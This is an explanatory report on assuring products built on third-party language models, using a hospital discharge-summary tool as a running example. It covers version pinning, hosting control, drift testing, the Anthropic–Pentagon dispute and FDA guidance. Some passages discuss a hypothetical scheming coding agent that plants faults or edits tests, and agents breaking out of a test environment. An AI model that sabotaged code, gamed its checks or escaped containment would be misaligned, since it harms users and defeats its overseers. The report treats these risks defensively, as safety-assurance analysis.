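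There is some evidence that pinned versions stay unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in one dated GPT-4o snapshot between June and December 2025. But customers largely have to trust the supplier, because none of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in its published safety tests. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, uses general names for the models it covers and does not match them to the dated snapshots in the API. Anthropic comes closest, because it states that it ran its Claude Opus 4.7 evaluations on the final released snapshot.

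Better labelling is possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a hash, like the checksum a firm could use to check a downloaded file, so a customer can request exactly the version it tested. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run that version.

Even when a firm can reliably pin a model to a fixed version, the pin may not cover the filters and hidden instructions around the model, and it ends when the supplier retires the version or closes the firm's account. Pinning also preserves the model's faults. If someone finds a way to trick the pinned model into revealing patients' notes, the fix may come only in a newer version. Until the firm has tested that version, it might have to choose between a model with a known weakness and an untested one.

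A change notice gives the firm time, but not the right to refuse the change. Suppliers also decide which changes to announce. Abraham and Bucknall want firmer rules that would require suppliers to disclose every change to filters, system prompts or routing, and to repeat their safety evaluations when a model's abilities or refusals shifted beyond a set threshold. They admit that a supplier could learn to do well on the standard tests while its model drifted in ways those tests don't measure.

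For the discharge tool, 90 days' notice would be enough for the 330 hours of reading, which would take one clinician about eight weeks. But suppliers sometimes need to make emergency changes, for instance to close a security hole, and may give no notice. The firm would then have to choose immediately between letting doctors use drafts from a model it had not tested and asking them to write every summary themselves.

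## How cloud hosting divides control among developer, host and customer

When a firm uses a model through an API, one company has often developed the model and another runs it. For instance, a firm can buy access to Anthropic's Claude models directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's or Google's cloud. That choice affects who can see the hospital's notes, who can alter the model and who can switch it off.

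### Four hosting arrangements

In the simplest of four arrangements, the developer hosts the model and serves it through its own API. In the second, a cloud company licenses and serves a closed model, one whose weights the developer does not publish. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* records, for example, that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence. In the third, the developer publishes the weights, and any company with enough computers can sell access to the model. In the fourth, the customer keeps the model inside a network that the developer cannot reach. Military and intelligence agencies do this for secrecy, and a hospital might do it for privacy.

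| Power over the model | Developer serves its own model | Cloud company serves a closed model | Many companies serve an open-weight model | Customer runs a closed model in a closed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the configuration | Developer, which may let customers pin a version | Developer supplies versions; host decides how long to offer them | Each host, for its own service | Customer |
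| Observe | Developer; customer sees its own requests and answers | Host; customer sees its own traffic; developer sees what the licence allows | Host; customer sees its own traffic | Customer |
| Change | Developer | Developer retrains; host sets filters and serving software | Each host, which can also retrain | Customer can add filters; developer can only supply a new model |
| Limit use | Developer | Host by filters; developer by training and contract | Each host; developer only by licence terms | Customer; developer only by training and contract |
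| Stop | Developer | Host; developer can end the licence | Each host, for its own service; nobody for every copy | Customer |

The table covers only the model. The firm and the hospital keep their powers over the rest of the discharge tool in every arrangement.

The last column looks best for the hospital's safety case, because the hospital could test a version in March and still be running it years later. But the hospital would also take over the host's work, such as securing the servers, watching for misuse and replacing the model when somebody finds a flaw. If the model in that closed network were open-weight, the hospital could also retrain it. In the third column, the firm can move to another host with the same weights if its current host raises prices or withdraws the model, provided that the new host runs them in the same way.

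### How concentrated hosting is

Most hosting contracts are private, so nobody outside the industry knows exactly how much of the industry a few companies control. The best available evidence comes from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, which used a language model to extract business ties from more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. Among the 740 companies with ties in computing and hardware, the best-connected tenth held 85.5% of those ties. Among the 1,204 companies with ties involving models, the best-connected tenth held 84.6%.

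The researchers also calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one company's share of all the ties. The index for computing and hardware is 0.054, so those ties are as concentrated as if about 18 companies held equal shares (1/0.054). For models, the equivalent number is about 28. Concentration has risen over time, even though the number of companies has grown.

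These figures are only a rough guide to hosting. The computing category includes chipmakers, and one of them, Nvidia, has the most ties outside its own cluster of any company in the category. The study counts a huge contract the same as a small one, and the researchers think that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration. They started their search from 36 model developers, so coverage is most complete around those companies. The extraction seems fairly reliable. When the researchers checked 50 ties by hand, 45 were entirely correct, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the sources for the other four.

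Concentration among cloud hosts could also undermine the precaution of buying the drafting tool and the error-checker from different companies. If both suppliers use the same host, one misconfigured set of servers could make the drafting tool omit a drug on the same day that the checker stops working properly. But an inspector would have fewer hosts to visit.

### How the host changes the model's behaviour

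A host can alter a model's answers without adding a filter or hidden instructions. It may quantize the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs more cheaply, or it may add a watermark or retrain the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how a customer could detect this. The customer collects answers from the host and answers from a trusted copy of the model, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. The statistic they used is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

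MMD² = (average similarity of two host answers) + (average similarity of two trusted answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one host answer and one trusted answer)

The test measures similarity with a simple comparison of the text. If the host runs the same model in the same way, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. With an average of only ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected a distortion about three times in four.

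In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. These results are now old, and different answers are not necessarily worse. But a firm that had tested its discharge tool on the released weights would have been wrong to assume that the test results applied to those eleven endpoints.

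The test needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and with a closed model only the developer or a licensed host can supply one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) judged "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models, against official services. At one seller, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. Passing the test would not prove that a seller always supplies the real model, because the test covers only the prompts tried.

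Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, has tried to check its hosts itself. Its first checker tested how the models call tools, which are other programs a model can use to get information or take action. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the checker sends a host a fixed set of prompts, then compares when the model calls a tool and what it requests with the results from Moonshot's own API.

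Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports that in November 2025 the model Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service and 1,984 on its faster one. It made 1,703 on the hosting company Fireworks, about 13% fewer than on the standard service. All 1,703 calls were correctly formed, so checking only their format would have found nothing wrong. If the discharge tool relied on the model to look up the prescribing record, it might produce more drafts written without that record on a host where the model called tools less often.

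Moonshot later widened its checks. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the Kimi K2.6 model, says that users kept reporting odd test scores after the release of K2 Thinking. Many came from wrong settings for how the model picks its next word, so Moonshot made its own API enforce the right ones. It then noticed a large gap between its own service and an outside host on one benchmark, tested other hosts and found that such differences were widespread. Its new tool runs six checks, including one with long answers, which can reveal damage from quantization that shorter tests miss. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each. A host could manage that, but the small firm could hardly repeat it every night.

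Moonshot is not a neutral judge, because it sells access to the same models and uses its own service as the standard. Some of the problems also came from files it distributed. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of trying to match the official results on that popular serving software, recommends using only copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, which arrange a conversation into the form the model expects. Moonshot therefore also works with the makers of serving software and lets hosts test new models before release. It plans to publish a table of hosts' results. These steps give it back some ability to observe how others run its models, but it still cannot make a host correct a setting or take a badly run copy offline.

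A developer can also make mistakes when it runs its own model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September. Anthropic served Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, on three kinds of chip. The first fault began on 5 August and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The other two came from changes Anthropic made on 25 and 26 August. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

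| Where the customer bought Claude | Share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers | Other two faults |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% at peak | No |
| Google Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | No |

Customers of the two licensed clouds were better off on this occasion, but that is little evidence about which kind of host is safer in general, because a fault in Amazon's or Google's own systems would have had the opposite effect. Bedrock customers also waited until 18 September for the complete repair of the first fault, two days after Anthropic had finished it on its own API and Vertex AI. Anthropic's part in that repair shows that a developer can keep some control over how a licensed cloud serves its model, so the columns in the table of arrangements overlap more than they appear to.

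The small firm's nightly run of 292 old sets of notes would probably not have revealed the first fault. If 0.8% of them went to the wrong servers, about two drafts would be affected, which is within normal chance variation. At the Bedrock peak of 0.18%, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one of the 292 was misrouted. A nightly test is much less useful for detecting a fault that affects a few requests in a thousand than for detecting a new model served to everyone.

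Anthropic had trouble finding the faults too. Its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also restricted when engineers could read users' conversations, which protected customers but kept engineers from seeing examples they needed. A host that serves hospitals would face the same choice between privacy and access, and a hospital would probably want the stricter privacy rules.

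In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another month of complaints to three changes in the company's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, and stated that the API was unaffected. A customer could therefore get worse results from the same model on the same servers because the integrator, here also the developer, had changed the software around the model.

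### What the developer can no longer see

A developer that serves its own model can look for people who misuse it and block them. It may lose this ability when somebody else hosts the model. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) shows how complete the loss can be.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and requires users to accept a usage policy. Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. On Claude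 Gov the monitoring software cannot intervene. It only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

The usage policy for the Department always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the court called this "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and had no direct view of what the Department did with Claude. Anthropic could vouch for how the model had behaved in its own tests, but not that nobody was using it for surveillance. It would have learned of a violation only if someone had reported it.

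In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Department's reasons in a memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during military operations. He also wrote that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Department would be operating a black box that might contain backdoors, or hidden ways in.

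Anthropic's evidence contradicted almost all of this. The company said that it supplied the model to the Department or a main contractor and had no further part in running it. It said it could not see the Department's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. It also said that the model did not change on its own, and that the only way to update it was to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers tested before anyone used it. In a separate appeal, Anthropic told the court that it had no "kill switch" (Axios, *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*, 2026).

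The Department did not rebut this evidence in the California case. Judge Rita Lin noted that it had backed away from the claim about access and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also found that the Department had based its risk assessment on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could have cleared up if asked, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

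A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the 2–1 majority thought the Department had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Department considered authorised. The judges noted that Anthropic says it builds restrictions into Claude. They had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they held that its actions were what mattered under the law.

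The two rulings concern different laws and emphasise different stages. Judge Lin's findings about access concern a copy that Anthropic has already delivered, over which it has almost no power. The appeals court's concern about design relates to training, before delivery, when Anthropic has a great deal of power. Choices made in training still affect the model after it is delivered. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to resolve the problem. Anthropic needed no backdoor to impose these limits, and they affected the agency's work, though nothing in the record suggests that the agency thought them malicious.

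The Department's tests of each new version reduce this danger but do not remove it, since a finite test can miss a rare behaviour. Any customer faces the same risk with any model whose workings nobody fully understands, so it is a poor reason to single out Anthropic, though it is a reason to test carefully and keep a second supplier. Judge Lin found no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model.

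Contracts can give a developer power over operations even without technical means of control. Michael stated in a declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two bans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But if a contract required such permission and the Department complied, an unanswered call could delay an operation. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeals court, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold access, alter it or attach conditions to it is a risk even if the supplier has no wish to sabotage anything.

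As the customer, the Department could stop using Claude, but not quickly. Its instructions allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Hegseth wanted the company to keep providing services for up to six months.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department hours after the break with Anthropic. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published. He was criticising a rival that had just gained from his company's loss, so his judgement deserves somewhat less weight.

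How much a layer of safety filters can do depends largely on where it runs. If OpenAI serves the model only from a cloud that it helps to operate, it could in principle keep the filters running, update them and notice attempts to get round them. If the model runs inside a network that OpenAI cannot enter, the customer could switch the filters off. Even in the cloud, secrecy rules might stop OpenAI from reading the prompts, in which case it could change the filters but would not know whether they worked.

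The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case with all its judges, and the case was still open in November 2026. Meanwhile, the Department may keep removing Claude and may bar contractors from using it in their work for the Department. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

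### When a contractor runs the tests

Hosting can also be divided before release, when a developer hires an outside firm to test a model. If the firm builds the test environment, it decides which machines the model can reach and keeps the logs, so it has several of a host's powers during the test. A developer that serves the model through its own API can still cut off access, but it may not know that a supposedly sealed environment has a route to the internet. The firm can inspect the network, but it may know less than the developer about what the model could do with that route.

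OpenAI ran both the models and the test environment in the Hugging Face incident, but it still took days to connect the attack to its own agents. If a contractor had run the environment, the victim would have had one more company to trace, and OpenAI and the contractor might each have assumed that the other was watching the outgoing traffic. McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* describes growing demands to hold AI companies legally responsible for their models' break-ins, which happened without the companies' knowledge. A developer is especially likely not to know about a break-in when another company runs the environment.

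The contract between the developer and the contractor could specify who confirms that the environment is sealed, who watches the traffic and who stops the run. The contractor is better placed to do the first two, but the developer may be the only one able to withdraw the model everywhere. If so, the contractor would have to alert the developer before the model could be withdrawn, and the model could keep acting in the meantime.

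## Building a safe product on a model one does not control

Medical-device makers were building products on other companies' software long before language models existed. A patient monitor may run on a commercial operating system whose developer issues updates without considering the monitor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, first issued guidance on this in 1999. In a later edition, *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), the agency accepts that a device maker who uses such software generally gives up control over its life cycle, but still holds the maker responsible for the safety of the device. So the FDA does not require control over every part before it will consider a safety claim, and sets other requirements instead.

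### Off-the-shelf software in medical devices

For each component, the FDA wants the maker to record the exact version, explain why it suits this device and describe its design limitations. It also asks whether the maker has a current list of the component's known bugs. The maker should supply the developer's test results and also test the component for use in its own device. Ideally, the device checks at every start-up that it has the right version and configuration, and if not, warns the operator and shuts down to a safe state. These are recommendations, and a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

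If a failure would probably kill or seriously injure someone if no precautions were taken, the FDA also asks the maker to show that the component's developer used sound methods and that arrangements exist to keep maintaining the component. Much of that evidence can only come from the supplier, so a maker of riskier devices depends more on its supplier's cooperation.

The firm behind the discharge tool could borrow much of this, even if the FDA would not treat a drafting tool as a medical device. It could run the start-up check on a downloaded model by comparing checksums, but for a model behind an API it could confirm only the version's name. A list of known bugs would also be harder to compile. Engineers can usually reproduce and fix the particular faults on an operating system's bug list, but a model's failures are more like tendencies, such as leaving out medicines when the notes are long,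 and a small change in wording may make them appear or disappear.

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, calls such components "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers general-purpose software not written for the device, and older software without adequate development records. Depending on how much harm the software could do, the device maker has to state what it needs the component to do, identify the version, check the developer's published faults for any that could be dangerous, and plan how to evaluate updates. The maker does not have to reconstruct records it cannot get.

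The standard sorts software into three safety classes. To work out which class applies, a maker must assume that the software will fail and ask what harm could follow, taking into account any precautions outside the software. This approach is useful for anyone building on a language model, because a firm can work out what a failure would lead to even if it cannot predict how often the model will fail.

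### Parts with conditions attached

The car industry approaches the problem from the supplier's side. A chip company sells the same chip to many carmakers and may design it before knowing which cars will use it. ISO 26262, the industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, lets the company analyse the chip as a "safety element out of context". This is the kind of analysis that one of the York engineers found so laborious for an electric motor.

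The supplier assumes a plausible car and decides what safety requirements the chip would have to meet and what the rest of the car would do, such as restart the chip with a separate timer if it stops responding. It designs the chip and argues for its safety on that basis, then gives the carmaker its assumptions of use, the conditions under which its safety claim holds. The carmaker checks each assumption against its real design. If the car has no such timer, the carmaker has to add one, get the chip changed, or show that the mismatch does not matter. Neither company controls the other, but both know what the supplier has promised and what the carmaker still has to do.

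A developer could do the same for a language model. The assumptions below are invented, but they are the kind the firm and the hospital would want for the discharge tool.

| Assumption the developer might state | Who can check it | What to do if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The notes for one patient run to no more than 50 pages | Firm | Have the software split longer notes and test the result, or leave those patients to the doctors |
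| The host runs the released weights without reducing their precision | Host | Repeat the developer's tests on the host's version |
| The patients are adults | Firm and hospital | Block the tool on children's wards |
| A doctor who has treated the patient reads every draft | Hospital | Do not rely on doctors to catch omissions |

The last row is the hardest to check. The hospital can confirm from its records that a doctor signed each draft, but not that she read it carefully. The assumptions must also be ones a real customer can meet. A developer could protect itself by assuming that users will verify every statement against the full patient record. Those checks would use up most of the time the tool saved, and a hospital that skipped them would have no safety claim to rely on.

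A developer could not analyse every use of a language model in this way, but it could make a safety claim about one family of uses, such as summarising hospital notes. Customers with other uses would be no better off than they are today, except that they would know the developer had made no safety claim about their use.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. On its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that it is not proposing policy, and it does not address whether it would need new legal powers. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists.

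Two years earlier, the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) had described the basic difficulty. The company that builds the application usually did not develop the model, which may change quickly and often and is generally not intended as a medical device itself. So the part most likely to change may come from a company that the FDA does not regulate as a device maker.

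For now, the agency wants makers to evaluate the whole product, "the final user-facing device, as configured", according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices through FDA review. The agency is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests of its knowledge and safe behaviour, and the maker would then confirm its performance in conditions close to real practice. In one option, called shadow deployment, the device works on real cases while its output stays hidden from the people giving care. The small firm could test its discharge tool this way on the hospital's notes without any control over the model.

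Such tests apply only to the version of the model that was tested, and the FDA recognises that its developer may later change it. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks what contracts and technical controls device makers could use to detect and respond to a developer's updates. After an update, the maker could repeat the tests it ran before release and compare the results.

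The difficulty is knowing when to repeat them. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that under the FDA's current quality rules, a design change is what prompts a maker to verify a device again after release. But a generative AI device may drift even if its maker changes nothing. If a host replaced the model behind the discharge tool overnight, the firm's engineers would have made no design change, and the firm might not test anything if it followed only its usual procedure.

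Device makers can already ask the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Another law firm's summary, Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), notes the tension between such plans and systems whose changes are hard to specify in advance. A device maker can hardly describe what a developer will do to a model next year, but it might be able to commit to using a new version only after that version passes a named set of tests. It could keep that commitment only if the supplier let it continue using the old version during testing.

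The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this. It argues that a study done before release captures one version of a model, frozen months before launch, and that monitoring catches failures no such study could predict. Innolitics sells this kind of work, and in 2024 it proposed to the FDA that makers rerun their tests every night to catch unannounced changes by a cloud supplier. Lenz is more doubtful that the FDA will agree, because the agency has suggested similar trades before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them.

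The exchange makes sense for a tool like the discharge drafter, whose failures happen often enough to measure and can often be corrected by doctors. It would make little sense for a device that started clot-dissolving drugs on its own, because monitoring might not reveal a rare error until it had killed a patient.

### A confidential file for the regulator

The discussion paper's most original idea for third-party models is a master file. The developer would send the FDA confidential information about its model, and with the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application. Hall Render lists possible contents, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, the known ways it fails, its results for different groups of patients, its safeguards, and the developer's commitments about updates. The FDA already accepts master files for other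 device components. According to the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA suggested using one for an AI model as early as 2024, in its minutes of talks about one of the firm's projects.

Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compares it to an arrangement the FDA uses for drugs, in the firm's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026). A gel capsule maker may not want to reveal its ingredients or methods to the drug maker that buys its capsules, but the FDA needs that information to assess the drug.

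The comparison also shows a limit of master files for integrators. A master file would not approve the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe, though it might never see the file. Suppose the file recorded that the model tends to overlook information in the middle of long documents. The FDA's reviewers would know this and could ask the firm behind the discharge tool how it handles long notes. But the firm would have designed the tool without knowing it, and its safety case still could not cite the file's contents as evidence. A secret capsule recipe is less of a problem, because the drug maker can test how the capsule dissolves and has fairly few other properties to worry about.

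The files would be voluntary, and the FDA's paper acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics hopes that publishing such information will help developers win customers in health care. That may be true for a developer that wants hospitals' business, but one with hundreds of millions of other users may not think the paperwork is worthwhile. Even if only a few developers filed, device makers could choose among them.

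Errors are also harder to diagnose when neither the regulator nor the device maker can inspect the model. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes this as a difficulty in attributing errors to the device itself. "Update notification commitments" and audit logs, both on the FDA's list, could help, because a maker that knew when the model had changed could start by examining the drafts from that day.

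### The RobotCorp trial

A master file would help the FDA judge a product, but the company building on the model would still have to make its own case. Barrett and colleagues tried to make such a case for RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use a third-party AI coding agent to write code for those robots. The researchers played the roles of the people involved and considered only the danger that the agent might be scheming and so could, for instance, deliberately put a dangerous fault in the code. They chose this danger partly because RobotCorp could try to use Google DeepMind's scheming case as a ready-made component of its own case.

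Since RobotCorp would not have DeepMind's oversight, the researchers withdrew that part of the support and developed a separate argument about how RobotCorp would oversee the agent's code. They then examined the claim that RobotCorp could take the agent out of use, and raised three challenges to it, all about timing:

- Some time passes between detecting a problem and responding to it.
- The agent's capabilities may grow during the period that the safety claim covers.
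- Some of its code may already be in products that RobotCorp has shipped.

The last challenge is the most awkward for a robot maker, because switching off the agent in the office would not affect the code already running in factories. RobotCorp would need a record of which code the agent had written and a way to update or stop robots already sold.

By the end of the trial, the analysis had changed the decision, the description of the system and the safety argument, all of which the method allows. The company may learn from an objection that safety depends on something outside the system as it first defined it, and then it has to widen the system's boundary. For RobotCorp, this could mean including the engineers who review the code and the software that tests it. Barrett and colleagues found that attacks on the assurance arrangements can lead to harm, and an agent that could edit the tests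 might use that access to get bad code past them.

A company that still cannot support its original claim can narrow its plans, for example by allowing the system only in less critical work. RobotCorp might let the agent write software for its accounts department but keep it away from the code that stops a robot arm when someone comes near. The accounts software would need a much less demanding safety case.

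The trial was mainly about whether the person who approves the system understands enough to be accountable for the decision. The researchers propose that she write a statement separating what she can personally explain and defend from what she takes on trust. For anything she takes on trust, she must give reasons for trusting the people who understand it. She also keeps a list of what she does not understand and notes whether her decision depends on each item.

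This works well for a product built on someone else's model. The manager at the discharge-tool firm does not know how the model was trained, but she can record that gap as harmless if her safety case relies only on tests of the finished tool. If the firm skipped tests on children's notes because the developer claimed the model handled them well, her decision would depend on that claim, and she would have to justify trusting it or keep the tool off the children's wards.

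The evidence for the method is limited. RobotCorp is fictional, and the researchers who devised the method also tried it out. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took them. The trial shows that people can carry out the analysis and that it can change their minds about a plan. It is still unknown whether real companies would make safer decisions with it.

### Component safety cases and what a customer can demand

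Barrett and colleagues conclude that customers would benefit if developers supplied component safety cases, which developers do not currently provide. A component safety case covers the general-purpose model, and a customer could build it into a larger argument about its own system. The proposal resembles the modular safety case that the York engineers suggested. RobotCorp's difficulties show that a component case should state any assumptions of use the developer's argument relies on, such as that an engineer reads every change the agent makes. RobotCorp could then check whether its own engineers do that, as a carmaker checks for a timer.

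Component cases would have an advantage over master files because the integrator could read them, but this might also make developers less willing to write them. A detailed account of how a model fails could help attackers and competitors, and an injured person might be able to quote an explicit claim of safety in court. A developer could reduce the risk from attackers and competitors by giving its case only to customers who agreed to keep it confidential.

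A large customer can ask for evidence before it signs a contract. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed such a scheme in 2024 in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*. The scheme centres on a system card, a standard form that records what is known about an AI system under headings such as performance, security, law, ethics and supply chain. Using the same form for every supplier makes it easier to compare them and see which questions they have not answered.

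National security agencies are well placed to use such a form because they are valuable customers and can refuse to buy a system if the supplier will not answer. They also need staff who can tell a good answer from a poor one. The small firm has neither the bargaining power nor the staff when it deals with a large model developer. A hospital group or a national health service might have both, and it could require the answers from any firm that wanted to sell it a drafting tool. The firm would then have to choose a model whose developer would provide them.

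A completed card, like a March test result, describes the system as it was when somebody filled in the form. The contract would have to require a new card whenever the supplier changed the model, and the customer would need time and staff to read it.

### Containing the model with ordinary engineering

The firm can limit the damage from the model's failures whatever a supplier discloses. The methods are old and mostly use parts of the product that the firm or the hospital controls.

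The simplest approach is to give the model narrow permissions. To draft a summary, it needs to read one patient's notes and return some text. It does not need to open other patients' records, change a prescription or send an email. If the surrounding software does not let it do these things, an update to the model will not change that. The FDA similarly suggests disabling USB ports on older devices to keep out unapproved software. RobotCorp could let its agent propose changes to a separate copy of the code but not approve them or alter the tests. Narrow permissions do not prevent bad drafts, because the discharge model must be able to write drafts.

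A product can also leave the model fewer decisions to make. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as using a language model to talk to people and a deterministic protocol to govern the medical part. An update to the model might make the conversation confusing, which could cause harm, but it would not change the protocol.

Independent checks come next, such as code that compares the medicines in a draft with the prescribing record. The firm may need a second model to catch faults that take judgement to recognise. The FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of using AI "supervisory agents" to monitor devices, and notes that somebody would have to evaluate those agents too.

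When a check stops a draft, or the firm stops trusting the model altogether, the hospital needs a fallback, which for this tool is a doctor writing the summary by hand. If that takes 20 minutes longer than correcting a draft, the Groningen hospital, with 1,065 discharges a week, would need 355 extra hours of doctors' time for each week without the tool, equivalent to about nine full-time doctors. A hospital that had cut staff because of the tool might be reluctant to switch it off, so the safety case should show where those hours would come from.

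Human review is the last layer, and it helps only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake. A doctor who has treated the patient for a week may notice that the blood thinner is missing, but a colleague covering the ward for one evening probably will not. With some products, no user could spot the mistake. The FDA gives the example of devices that measure something or analyse a signal, whose users may have no independent way to judge the result.

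### How an update can weaken two layers at once

Suppose that the discharge model makes a serious error in 1% of its drafts and that the firm's check catches 90% of those. The share of drafts that get past the check with a serious error is:

share that get through = failure rate × (1 − share of failures caught)

Suppose a model fails on 1% of drafts and a check misses 10% of those failures. The share of drafts that are failures and get through is then 1% × 10%, or 0.1%. If the host installs an update, and the new model fails on 5% of drafts while the check catches only 60% of the failures, that share rises to 5% × 40%, or 2%.

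| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 1% | 5% |
| Share of those that the check catches | 90% | 60% |
| Drafts that the check stops, per week | About 10 | About 32 |
| Bad drafts that get through, per week | About 1 | About 21 |

The weekly figures are based on the Groningen hospital's 1,065 discharges and the assumption that the check never stops a good draft. Twenty times as many bad drafts get through because the model fails five times as often and the check misses four times the share of failures, 40% instead of 10%.

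A check can become less effective when the model changes, even if the check stays the same, because its designers usually built it around the failures they had seen. For example, the old model may have tended to cut the list of medicines short, so the check looked for short lists. If the new model writes lists of the right length but sometimes names the wrong drug, the check will miss many of its errors. Even if the check still caught 90% of errors, 0.5% of drafts would get through with one. It would have to catch 98% to bring that share back to 0.1%.

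It would therefore be a mistake to certify the check once and assume it will compensate for whatever the model does. A more cautious calculation would assume, as IEC 62304 does, that the software will fail. If every draft were wrong, the share of drafts getting through would equal the share the check misses, which was 10% even before the update. Only a check that catches every instance of a particular error can support a promise that does not depend on the model. The comparison with the prescribing record comes close to catching every missing medicine.

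The firm could count the drafts the check stops each week, which would be about ten before the update. If it switched off the tool whenever the weekly count reached 20, it would do so by chance only about once in nine years if nothing had changed. After the update, the count would reach 20 in the first week about 99% of the time. By then about 21 bad drafts would already have reached the doctors, and how many reached patients would depend on how carefully the doctors read them.

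But the number of stopped drafts can also stay the same while the tool gets much worse. If the new model failed on 5% of drafts and the check caught only 18% of the failures, it would stop 0.9% of drafts, as before, while 4.1% would fail and still get through, 41 times as many as at the start. The firm would see the usual ten or so stopped drafts a week and conclude that nothing was wrong.

Someone therefore has to read some of the drafts that passed. The FDA's paper lists review of a sample by independent clinicians among its monitoring options. Reading 50 passed drafts a week at five minutes each would take a clinician a little over four hours. With 4.1% of drafts getting through with an error, she would find at least one in about 88% of weeks, compared with about 5% before the update. For the milder case in the table, the chance is about 65% a week, so she might need two or three weeks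 to notice. Counting stopped drafts works better in that case, and the firm would do well to use both.

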